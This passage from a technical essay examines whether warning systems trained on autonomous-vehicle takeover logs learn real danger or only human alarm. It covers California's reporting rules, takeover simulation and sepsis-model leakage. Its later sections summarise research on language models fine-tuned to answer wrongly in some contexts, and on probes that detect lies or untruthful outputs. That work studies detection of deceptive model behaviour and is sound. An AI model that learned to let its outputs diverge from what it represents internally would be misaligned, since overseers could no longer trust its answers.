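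The reported causes need similar caution. Banerjee and colleagues attributed 64% of disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the road and decide what to do. The analysis of company reports mentioned in the previous section attributed more than 80% to drivers who felt uncomfortable or took over as a precaution. Both findings can be true, since a driver may feel uncomfortable because the software has misjudged a gap. But the cause in each filing is the company's explanation after the event, so a model trained on these descriptions would learn how companies classify their failures.

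The reports also gave reaction times for some disengagements. *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) found an average of 0.83 seconds, and Banerjee and colleagues found about the same. Ordinary drivers were much slower, averaging 2.72 seconds in the review of takeover experiments, as one would expect, since safety drivers are trained and paid to watch. The safety drivers' times were measured from the start of the disengagement until they took control, so, as in the experiments, they leave out the time needed to notice a hazard.

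Dixit and colleagues also found signs that drivers were adapting to the cars. Reaction times grew longer as drivers accumulated automated miles, which they interpret as growing trust. Drivers also became more likely to take over manually after more disengagements by the system itself. If that interpretation is right, the meaning of a takeover changed during a test programme in response to the car's recent behaviour. The data were observational and came from a handful of companies, so changes in cars and routes could explain part of these patterns.

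### The argument over keeping the reports

Companies had criticized the disengagement metric for years. The Verge collected their complaints in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* (2020). Cruise, then a large robotaxi developer, called it a myth that disengagements give a meaningful signal about readiness for commercial service. Waymo complained that the metric gave no relevant insight into its technology.

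Companies raised more specific objections during the latest rulemaking, according to the California DMV's summary. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, argued that disengagements have no standard meaning, that companies over-report routine steps, and that counting disengagements could discourage safety drivers from intervening. Volkswagen proposed counting harsh braking, system failures and traffic violations instead. Waymo wanted the state to stop collecting disengagements from mature test programmes, and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, wanted to eliminate the requirement. Zoox estimated that the proposed reports together would cost the industry more than $50 million.

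The argument that public counts discourage drivers from taking over is the most serious one for anyone who uses takeovers as labels. In the supervisor model from the theory section, public scrutiny of the count raises $k$, the penalty for stepping in. A driver who knows each takeover makes the company look worse may wait a little longer, which removes some false alarms and adds some missed dangers. The industry group raised this as a risk, and the DMV's summary gives no evidence of how often it happened. Companies could reduce the problem by keeping drivers unaware of the published totals, or at least by never judging drivers on them.

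Local governments and safety groups wanted more data. *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (SFCTA, 2025), from the county's transport planning agency, asked the state to set performance standards that included disengagement rates. It also asked for the same reports from testing and commercial service, with mileage broken down by place, type of road and time of day. The city's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), asked the DMV to keep publishing disengagements and to add their locations, so that independent researchers could look for patterns. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a national campaign group, asked for monthly reports of disengagements, hard braking and system failures.

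There is a statistical reason for wanting a measure more frequent than crashes. Under the new rules, a company developing ordinary-sized vehicles can move from one permit phase to the next after 50,000 miles. If its cars have no crashes in that distance, the data are still compatible (at the usual 95% confidence) with one crash every 16,700 miles:

$$\text{upper limit} \approx \frac{3}{50{,}000} = \frac{1}{16{,}700}\ \text{per mile}.$$

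That rate is far worse than an ordinary driver's. SFCTA proposed at least a million miles, which would lower the limit to one crash per 333,000 miles. In the meantime, an imperfect warning sign may be better than none. The case for using disengagements is weaker, because a frequent event helps only if its frequency rises and falls with the risk. Companies choose which disengagements to count, and the filings from Uber, Apple and Waymo give little reason to think those counts follow the risk.

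Waymo instead proposed comparing an experienced company's crash rates with those of human drivers. This method relies on real outcomes rather than anyone's judgement about a takeover. The California DMV rejected the proposal because small fleets can't produce statistically useful crash data and the department wanted information in near real time.

### The rules approved in April 2026

An earlier draft of California's rules would have made disengagement reports monthly instead of annual, a change SFMTA (2024) welcomed. After the comment period in mid-2025, the DMV instead removed the reports altogether in its revised text of December 2025. The rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) were finalised on 28 April 2026. The department said that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful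 safety insights".

For tests with a safety driver, the replacement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", called a system failure here. California DMV's *Express Terms*, the draft legal text, defines this as a malfunction in the automated driving system or another vehicle system that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving, and it includes degraded performance. A company reports a system failure when the test driver takes over in response to it, but does not report takeovers for other reasons under this heading.

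Each monthly report gives the time, the coordinates and the cause in plain language. Two further records cover hard braking and immobilisation, when a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to move it. Companies had 120 days from the effective date to start reporting their test data.

| Record | What triggers a report | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement (old rule) | The system detects a failure, or safety requires a takeover | Dangers that nobody acted on |
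| System failure | The driver takes over in response to a malfunction or degraded performance | Takeovers where the company finds no malfunction |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Hazards the car didn't brake for, and most city streets |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in traffic and needs manual help | Cars that keep moving when they should stop |

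To meet the braking threshold, a car must lose 3 m/s, or about 7 mph. This takes 0.6 seconds at the minimum deceleration of 5 m/s², so braking that lasts only half a second must be slightly harder to count. Waymo had asked for a threshold of 8 m/s² and a drop of 7 mph within a second, which it said could cut the number of reports by more than 98%. The California DMV replied that this would exclude many safety-relevant conflicts.

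In a December 2025 letter, San Francisco's transport agency objected to the 35 mph threshold (SFMTA, 2025). It noted that almost no street in the city except its freeways has a limit of 35 mph or more, although most automated driving in California had taken place in the city. Pedestrians and cyclists can die at lower speeds, and cars are least likely to encounter them on freeways. The agency asked the state to at least include braking for vulnerable road users on any street, but the published threshold did not change.

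### What the narrower label gains and loses

Counting only disengagements attributed to a system failure as danger labels excludes most takeovers for comfort, navigation or general unease. In the 10,000-moment example, the person made 80 necessary interventions and 300 needless ones. Suppose a company attributes 50 of the necessary ones and 10 of the needless ones to a system failure. The share of labels that mark real danger then rises from 21% to 83%, but the labels cover only 50 of the 100 dangerous moments, down from 80.

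These numbers are invented, and the true ones depend on how companies interpret "malfunction". A broken cable clearly counts. But if the software correctly detects a cyclist and wrongly predicts that she will wait, so the driver has to brake, every component may have worked as designed. A company could call this degraded performance or a reasonable prediction that turned out wrong. SFMTA did not necessarily oppose the change, but it described the new term as "entirely subjective" and possibly worse than the old one. It also asked to see the data templates meant to make reports uniform, which the state had not released for public comment.

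The list of permitted causes adds to the uncertainty because it includes weather, construction, road conditions and the actions of other road users, as well as software and hardware issues. The DMV may intend a broad reading, in which any situation the car can't handle is a failure. A narrow reading would exclude takeovers in which a working system made a bad decision. A warning system trained on records kept under the narrow reading would learn to detect broken equipment but would learn little about bad decisions, such as misjudging a cyclist.

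The old rule clearly counted braking for the cyclist in the opening example as a takeover required for safety. Under the new rules, it is a system failure if the company decides that failing to detect her was a malfunction. It probably isn't a braking event, because those occur in autonomous mode, which the driver switches off by braking. Volkswagen asked how to measure braking when both the driver and the system are involved, and the DMV answered by restating the threshold. The street's speed limit may also rule out a braking report. The state might therefore have no record of the takeover. The company's own log would still include it, since the repeal doesn't stop anyone from recording takeovers for training.

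A disengagement report depended first on a driver's decision, made in a second or so with a view of the road. A system-failure report still needs a driver to take over, but an engineer or compliance officer must then attribute the takeover to a malfunction. That person has recordings and time to think, which should reduce errors, but also works for a company that has an interest in the answer.

Hard-braking reports are more promising for separating danger from alarm, because they include two measurements of the situation. These are the gap $s$ to the object that the car braked for and the closing speed $c$. If the object keeps its speed, the constant deceleration needed to avoid it is

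$$b = \frac{c^2}{2s}.$$

A car closing at 8 m/s on an object 8 metres away must brake at 4 m/s² to avoid a collision, so hard braking was justified. If the gap is 40 metres, the car needs only 0.8 m/s². Braking at more than 5 m/s² was then either a false alarm or a response to something other than the gap and closing speed. A researcher could sort thousands of events this way without asking people what they felt. However, the formula assumes that the car measured the gap correctly, and a falsely detected object would also have a recorded gap and closing speed.

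As SFMTA noted, a braking event can reflect excellent driving or careless driving that nearly caused a crash. It also marks only hazards the car responded to, while a takeover can mark one the car missed, so replacing takeover records with braking records changes which dangers are visible. Keeping both would have been more informative, at least for research, and the cost objection applies much less to takeovers that companies already log automatically.

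### How to replay a takeover without the driver

None of these records contains the counterfactual outcome. A company can estimate it by returning to the moment of the takeover in a simulator and leaving the software in control:

1. Engineers take the recording from a few seconds before the takeover and reconstruct the road, the car and everyone nearby.
2. They remove the driver's steering and braking, and run the driving software on the simulated scene.
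3. A model of the vehicle turns the software's commands into motion, including delays in the brakes and the grip of the tyres.
4. Other road users either repeat their recorded movements or follow a model of how people react.
5. The simulator checks whether the car touches anything. If it does, engineers estimate how severe the impact would be.
6. They repeat the run with small changes in speeds, angles and timing, because one run can turn a near miss into a contact or the reverse.

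Early on, Google simulated what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Its engineers could predict the movements of the car and of nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and generate thousands of variations of one event. They used the results to judge which takeovers mattered for safety and what to fix first.

In the notation of the theory section, the simulator produces an estimate $\hat Y_0$ of whether harm would have followed. Averaging over the variations gives a probability of harm. If the car hits the cyclist in 300 of 1,000 runs, the estimated probability is 30%, given the chosen range of variations. A developer can train a warning system on that probability instead of treating every takeover as certain danger.

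### The Google and Waymo results

Google's first disengagement report covers September 2014 to November 2015, when its cars drove 424,331 automated miles on California's public roads. The company reported 341 disengagements. In 272 of them the technology detected a failure, and in the other 69 the company judged that safe operation had required the driver to take control. Google replayed those 69 events in simulation and found that 13 would have ended in contact with another object without the takeover. Two of the 13 involved traffic cones, and the company blamed another driver's recklessness for three.

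Drivers averted contact in 13 of 69 takeovers, or 19%. With so few events, the underlying share could plausibly be from 11% to 30%. If hitting cones doesn't count as harm, the observed share falls to 11 of 69, or 16%.

Even 19% is far too high as an estimate for takeovers in general. The 69 were only the disengagements that Google considered necessary for safety, and its drivers disengaged the system many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. If there were 5,000 disengagements and none of the unreported ones averted a contact, only about 0.3% of the total did. A developer who labelled all 5,000 as danger would have nearly 400 false labels for every correct one. The simulator results therefore support very different conclusions depending on which takeovers go into the training set.

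The other 56 takeovers weren't necessarily mistakes, since good supervision produces many false alarms. Some may also have prevented harm other than contact, such as a cyclist swerving into a kerb to avoid the vehicle.

Google also used simulated contacts to measure progress. Eight of the 13 occurred in about 53,000 miles at the end of 2014, and five in about 370,000 miles during 2015. The rate fell about elevenfold, from one per 6,600 miles to one per 74,000. This is a better measure than the number of takeovers, which can fall just because drivers relax and intervene less. But relaxed drivers also reduce the number of simulated contacts, because only takeovers are replayed. To measure safety, the rate also needs to include the contacts that really happened.

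*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million automated miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them driven with a trained operator behind the wheel. It reports 47 contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have followed if the operator had not taken over. Eight of the 47, real and simulated together, were severe enough to deploy an airbag. Nearly all of the contacts involved a mistake by another road user.

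A crash record alone would have contained only 18 of these 47 events, or 38%, which is a strong argument for simulation. The simulations also give a rare estimate of how well supervision works. If they are right, operators prevented 29 of the 47 contacts, or 62%. Not all of the 18 real contacts resulted from lapses of attention, because an operator can't prevent some contacts, such as when another car hits a stationary one from behind.

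Schwall and colleagues don't give the number of takeovers they simulated, so the share that averted contact is unknown. For a crude estimate, we can use the 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles that Waymo reported in California for 2019. At that rate, 6.1 million miles would produce about 460 reportable disengagements, and the 29 averted contacts would be 6% of them. This is only a rough guide, because Phoenix has different roads and Waymo may have simulated many takeovers that California's rule didn't cover. Like Google's 19%, this estimate suggests that even takeovers a company considers important usually don't avert a contact.

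### What the simulator has to assume

The hardest assumption is how other people would have reacted if the safety driver hadn't taken over. Suppose the driver brakes for the cyclist on the suburban street, and she rides across because the car is stopping. If the simulator replays her recorded path while the simulated car keeps its speed, they collide. A real cyclist might have stopped when she noticed that the car wasn't slowing, but the recording shows only how she responded to a braking car, so nobody knows what she would have done.

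Replaying recorded movements usually makes other road users too passive, which adds collisions, while giving everyone quick reactions reduces collisions. For example, if the simulated road users in Google's replays had avoided half of the contacts that completely passive ones would have had, passive road users would have produced 26 contacts instead of 13, and the share of useful takeovers would have been 38% instead of 19%. Any published share should be reported under both assumptions to show how much it depends on this choice.

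The car's perception errors can also make the simulation wrong. An engineer who reconstructs the scene from the car's own list of detected objects will leave out anything the car failed to detect. If the car missed a cyclist, the replay will show no collision, and the engineer will count the takeover as a false alarm in the kind of case where the driver was most needed. Engineers can prevent this by reviewing the raw video and adding missing objects by hand, but they can't add an object that no camera captured, such as a cyclist the driver glimpsed through a side window.

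Labeling a recorded takeover correctly requires replaying it with the software version that was driving at the time, because the danger $d_\pi(x)$ depends on the policy that stays in control. If the company replays last month's takeover with this month's software and the car stops in time, the result is useful evidence that the new version can handle the scene, but the driver may still have been right to take over from the old one.

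Replaying takeovers also doesn't reveal dangers that never led to one, such as the 20 that the person missed in the 10,000-moment example. To search for near misses, a company could replay random stretches of uninterrupted driving with slightly different timing. This would take far more computation, and most runs would be uneventful, but it would catch cases in which the car and the driver both overlooked a hazard and avoided harm only by luck.

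The company that built the car also selects the events, builds the simulator and decides whether the result is realistic. This can bias the results even if no one is dishonest. An engineer will look for an error in the simulation if a replay ends in an implausible collision, but will look less closely at a replay that ends safely. Over many events, this would lower the number of simulated contacts. An outside team could check for this bias by reviewing a random sample of both kinds of replay without knowing which results the company had accepted.

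Engineers can test a simulator directly by starting it a few seconds before a real contact, or before a close call that nobody interrupted, and checking whether it predicts what happened. The test could use Waymo's 18 real contacts and a much larger set of harmless encounters. A simulator that fails shouldn't be used to label takeovers, where the outcome without intervention is unknown. Even one that passes may still be wrong about takeovers, because drivers intervene in scenes that look worse than average.

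In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's software in place of a human driver. The software avoided all 52 collisions when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 32 of 39 when it replaced the one who had to respond. The cases were actual crashes, so the danger was certainly real and their selection did not depend on a safety driver's decision to take over. However, the results apply to situations in which people crash, and an automated car may make its own characteristic errors on roads where a human driver would have no trouble.

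### Fleets without a safety driver

When a company removes the safety driver, takeover labels stop. A remote assistant can advise a driverless car, but typically does so when the car requests help, so the resulting labels cover situations that the car detected as difficult. This is the robot-gated arrangement from the first section, except that nobody is in the car to take over when it fails to request help. Companies can still use crashes, hard braking and immobilisations as labels. Under the new rules, police can also send them a notice when a car breaks a traffic law.

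California's order against Waymo in November 2026 concerned an error that can be absent from most of these records. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" after cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Three had driven into an active closure on US 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), and Waymo said that there had been no collisions or injuries there. A safety driver would probably have taken over at the first cones, and the takeover would have labeled the error. If a driverless car enters a closure without braking hard or getting stuck, the company gets no such signal that anything is wrong.

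## Tests that separate predicting danger from predicting human alarm

Developers usually test a warning system trained on takeovers using other takeovers held out of training. This test can't distinguish the two kinds of reporter if supervisors never make mistakes, and it gives the human-simulating reporter a higher score if they do, as in the example of the 10,000 moments.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls the error-free case "perfect aliasing". It concerns probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state, much as a reporter reads a world model's. Researchers often fit a lie-detecting probe on prompts that call for truthful answers. The true answer is then always the answer the task calls for, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. If the task instead calls for lying about yes-or-no questions, the two answers become opposites, and the probe's AUCs for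 truth and for the prescribed answer sum to exactly 1 (for example, 0.9 and 0.1). More fitting data of the same kind would not show which answer the probe tracks, because that requires cases where the two answers differ.

A high held-out score can also depend on how the recordings end. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports tests of two language models fine-tuned to find the step at which a recorded task went wrong. The tuned models found the annotated step in at least 310 of 311 held-out records. When the records were extended past the error, with the error unchanged, their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Before fine-tuning, the larger model lost only 4.5 points from the same change. Takeover logs have a similar pattern, because automated driving always stops just after the moments labelled dangerous.

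A deciding test therefore needs moments when danger and alarm differ, and a record of the danger that doesn't come from the supervisor.

### Hospital warnings that pick up clinicians' suspicions

The nearest real-world equivalent is hospital systems that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These systems use the patient's electronic record, which contains both measurements of the patient and the tests and drugs that clinicians ordered. Those orders reveal what the clinicians already suspected.

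*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the Epic sepsis model, which is widely used in US hospitals. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. The data covered 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 with sepsis. Kamran and colleagues took the highest score from each stay and repeated the calculation with three cut-off times. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised the illness.

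| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria, so a warning could come before the official onset and still give them no new information.

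An earlier cut-off leaves less data, so copying clinicians doesn't explain the whole drop. The typical record contained 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. An earlier cut-off also leaves fewer scores from which to take the highest. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two cut-offs, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By rough subtraction, having earlier and less data could explain 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop. The other 0.06 is better evidence that the model relied on what clinicians had done.

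Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, gave a model almost nothing except clinicians' actions. They used demographic details, information available at admission and first-day billing records from 42.9 million admissions at 973 US hospitals. A billing record shows that someone ordered a blood test but doesn't show the result. They compared the model with published models trained on full medical records, including test results and notes.

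| Outcome | AUC from billing records | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The similar scores show that clinicians' actions contain much of the information needed to predict these outcomes. They don't prove that the full-record models used that information, since a model could reach the same score from the patient's measurements. The two sets of models also came from different hospitals. Even the timing of a blood test can be informative, since a test in the middle of the night usually means that somebody was worried. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues note that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count are more likely to survive three years than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual time.

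A developer could easily run the same check on a car by counting only warnings given before the driver showed any concern, such as moving a foot towards the brake. This would exclude warnings that had picked up the driver's own braking, which often begins just before the logged disengagement. The check is useful but not decisive, because a reporter could pass it by recognising the kinds of street that make drivers nervous.

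The size of the drop in Michigan doesn't estimate how much of a driving warning's accuracy comes from copying human alarm, because that alarm enters the two models differently. Epic's model was meant to predict sepsis, and clinicians' suspicions entered through its inputs, so a developer could remove them. A driving model trained on takeovers has the person's alarm as its training target, so changing the inputs doesn't remove it.

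Outcomes are also easier to observe in a hospital. Many patients still meet the sepsis criteria after clinicians begin treatment, so Kamran and colleagues could count them. Braking usually removes all trace of the collision within seconds. (Successful early treatment can hide some hospital outcomes too.)

In hospitals, alarm may come well before the harm label. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A model trained on that definition is trained to predict a later moment than when clinicians would act, so a model that predicts their alarm might be more useful. In driving, however, trust in the automation can delay alarm until it is too late to prevent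 harm.

### Language models that learn from weaker supervisors

Experiments with language models can measure copying more directly, because researchers choose the supervisor's mistakes and know the right answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for a fallible human:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
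2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

They then measured how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student had closed:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

PGR stands for "performance gap recovered". If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of 0.

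On a range of language tasks, a GPT-4 student trained by a much weaker, GPT-2-level supervisor recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Students typically recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the errors. Rewarding the student for confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised recovery on the language tasks to nearly 80% for the largest gap between supervisor and student.

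Some students' accuracy against the true labels rose at first, then fell with further training as they learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment according to the true labels gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than stopping according to the supervisor's labels. A developer who uses held-out takeovers to decide when to stop training risks the same loss.

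The kind of error mattered as much as the number of errors. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, students were much more accurate than the labels they learned from. Students improved little on a supervisor that used a subset of their own features, which let them reproduce its mistakes exactly. This matches the theory section's distinction between random and patterned errors.

A more extreme version added the supervisor's answer to every question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence reward, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it. Takeover recordings may come close to this condition, because they show the driver braking and a world model trained on them learns to predict the braking.

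Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that these students may have lacked the features needed to imitate a small model, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour well.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested probes instead of whole models. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. In an addition task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output agree, and tested them on Bob's, where the two often differ.

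The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When the researchers trained the probes only on easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best type still recovered 75%. So a small reporter can track what a model represents even where the model's output is wrong. Probes worked best on the middle layers, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the output instead. This gives some support to the theory section's idea of keeping reporters away from the later stages of a model's computation.

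A reporter trained on takeovers starts from a worse position than the probes trained on Alice's labels, because her labels were correct and takeover labels can reflect the supervisor's mistakes. It more closely resembles the reverse experiment, in which Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's systematically wrong answers. When the name changed to Alice, the model gave correct answers, but the probes did not switch to them. A reporter trained on one supervisor's labels might likewise keep that supervisor's blind spots, even with a world model that predicts the road correctly.

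### What the 2025 and 2026 follow-ups found

Human labels can limit a model that knows more than the labellers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five people labelled a task at which language models are much better than humans, and were right 60% of the time. A method that used no human labels, but searched for answers that were consistent with each other according to the model, reached 80%, as high as training on correct labels. The method failed to find the researchers' secret preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem indicated it. Similarly, a label-free method could find a world model's representation of collisions only if that representation were already prominent.

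A method can also learn a prominent feature instead of the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods trained without labels or only on easier tasks. On maths problems, mentioning in the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. A driver's likely reaction could be an equally prominent feature of a traffic scene, and discarding the takeover labels would not remove it.

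Rare dangers were also difficult to detect. Canavan and colleagues tried to detect malicious computer commands using training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, and only a probe trained on a separate, easier task exceeded an AUC of 0.75. Driving logs contain at least as high a proportion of safe examples.

The closest analogue to separating danger from alarm is a dataset in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), where true statements violate the user's expectations and false ones satisfy them. Probes trained on any one ordinary type of truth worked on the other ordinary types, but did poorly on this dataset and on lies that flatter the user. Mallen and colleagues' good results therefore don't guarantee that a probe will track the truth when a person expects something else. A probe trained on all of these types together did well on all of them, which suggests that the training data should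 include some cases where the truth differs from what the person expects.

Researchers have also looked for better ways to train on flawed labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses checking whether the student already knows the answer before relying on the supervisor's label. For supervisors whose errors follow a pattern, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. Retraining this way could help with a nervous driver's scattered false alarms, but it would not help if the student had learned to be confident that a street with a hidden cyclist was empty.

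The largest improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents search for methods that would help a small student recover the gap. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two researchers had tuned over seven days. One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates for each example how likely the supervisor is to miss a positive case or raise a false alarm, and corrects the labels accordingly. This is the correction by $m(x)$ and $f(x)$ from the theory section, with the student's own predictions in place of known outcomes.

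When Wen and colleagues tried that method on a larger model with production data, it gave a 0.5-point improvement, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the model's weak initial predictions. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked and get a score for how well those answers matched the truth, whereas a developer with only a takeover log has no such score to improve.

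### A test protocol for takeover-trained reporters

A similar test for driving would need a simulator or a closed track, where engineers can stage a collision course and let it play out against a soft dummy. It could run as follows:

1. Train the reporter on an ordinary takeover log, then freeze it and its alarm level.
2. Train a control reporter on the same world model's latent state, using known outcomes as labels. It shows how much about the danger a reporter could extract.
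3. Stage pairs of scenes that look the same from the driver's seat but differ in danger, and add frightening scenes in which nothing will happen.
4. Have drivers supervise these scenes, and count how many intervene.
5. Repeat the scenes with nobody able to intervene, and count collisions.
6. Compare the frozen reporter's warnings with both counts.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row covers 100 variations of a scene, and the reporter receives data from the roof sensor and video of the driver.

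| Scene | Collisions if nobody intervenes | Drivers who intervene | Direct reporter | Human-simulating reporter | Warnings (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist rides out in plain view | 100 | 92 | Yes | Yes | 95 |
| Cyclist behind a van rides out | 100 | 5 | Yes | No | 38 |
| Cyclist behind a van stays put | 0 | 5 | No | No | 12 |
| Cyclist rides steadily near the edge of the lane | 0 | 60 | No | Yes | 51 |
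| Cyclist rides out in plain view while the driver looks at a phone | 100 | 40 | Yes | Less often | 94 |

The first row only confirms that the reporter works. A reporter that simulates the driver would warn equally often in the next two scenes. This one warns 26 percentage points more often when the cyclist is about to ride out, so it has learned something about danger that the drivers couldn't see. With 100 runs of each scene, the true difference could plausibly be from 15 to 37 points.

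Suppose the control reporter warns in 80 of the dangerous van scenes and 4 of the harmless ones, a difference of 76 points. The takeover-trained reporter then recovers 26/76, or about a third, of what the latent state makes available. This is the PGR with the drivers as supervisor, since their own difference is zero. The fourth row, however, indicates that the reporter has also learned to predict the drivers' nervousness about steady cyclists. A real reporter could easily predict a mixture of danger and alarm, and one overall score would hide this.

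Testing the effect of supervisors' different takeover thresholds requires a separate experiment. Two people watch the same recorded drives and mark where they would take over, and the developer trains one reporter on each person's marks. If one person is more cautious everywhere, both reporters may rank the scenes identically whether they have learned to predict danger or alarm, so matching rankings would not show which they had learned.

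A better pair would be a supervisor wary of cyclists and one wary of lorries. The developer sets both reporters to warn equally often and shows them harmless scenes with cyclists or lorries. Direct reporters would give no warnings in these scenes. If the first reporter warned about 50 of 100 harmless cyclists and 10 of 100 harmless lorries, and the second reporter's counts were reversed, each would have learned to predict its own supervisor's alarm.

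The last part of the test uses ordinary driving, with collisions and replayed takeovers as the outcomes. Suppose that, in the 10,000-moment example, the reporter under test raises 250 warnings. It catches 78 of the 80 dangers that the supervisor caught and 12 of the 20 that the supervisor missed, and its other 160 warnings repeat the supervisor's false alarms. Its precision for danger is 36%, compared with 21% for the perfect copy.

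### Results that would stay ambiguous

A reporter that catches dangers the supervisor missed may still be predicting human alarm rather than danger. If the supervisor missed those 12 dangers because of a badly timed blink, a reporter that predicts what drivers usually do would catch them too. Staged scenes that nearly every driver misses avoid this problem, so replaying ordinary takeovers can't replace them.

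If the takeover-trained reporter doesn't warn about the hidden cyclist, either it is simulating the driver or the world model never represented the cyclist. The control reporter helps distinguish these explanations. If it warns, the information was available and the takeover-trained reporter didn't use it. If it doesn't warn either, the world model probably didn't represent the cyclist, although a more complex reporter might still have found the information.

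A warning about the hidden cyclist is hard to interpret if the training log contains similar riders who came into view in time. As with openpilot's braking predictions, the reporter could then warn because it expected the driver to be alarmed shortly. Engineers would need to leave such cases out of the training log and, in the test, keep the cyclist hidden until it is too late to react. (For a company that only wants fewer collisions, a reliable forecast of later alarm may be good enough.)

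Harmless scenes also need many repetitions. If 100 runs with the steady cyclist produce no collision, the true risk could still be as high as 3%, so a warning designed to sound at a 1% risk might be correct. Ruling out a 1% risk takes about 300 runs without a collision.

The row with the distracted driver is informative only if the reporter receives video of the driver. A reporter that receives only road data gives the same answer whether the driver is distracted or attentive, whatever it has learned. If the reporter does receive video, an unchanged answer shows that it isn't simulating this particular driver, but it might still be simulating an attentive one. The reporter might also warn more often when the driver looks at the phone. It would then be predicting whether a crash will happen, which depends on the driver, rather than whether harm would follow without a takeover.

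Replayed outcomes can mislead if the simulator and the reporter miss the same hazards. For example, a cyclist whom the sensors missed is absent from both the replay and the reporter's input. Real collisions and track tests with dummies don't have this problem, but they provide far fewer cases.

A developer might not need many known outcomes to choose between training labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that learn from several flawed supervisors. It constructs two worlds that a developer cannot tell apart without true labels, but where the better mix of supervisors differs, so some true labels are necessary. The number needed to choose a mix depends on what remains unknown about the differences between the candidates, not on the size of the student's internal representation. With ten supervisors, at most nine unknown quantities matter, even if the latent state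 contains thousands of numbers. The proofs cover linear students and squared error. A reporter that computes a weighted sum on a frozen world model is close to this case, but the theorem does not cover the usual step of converting that sum to a probability.

If the reporter fails, the developer can add some of the staged scenes to its training data, as the results from the probe trained on every type of truth suggest. The next test has to use a different kind of hidden danger, such as a car approaching from behind a wall, because the reporter might otherwise pass only because it had learned about vans.

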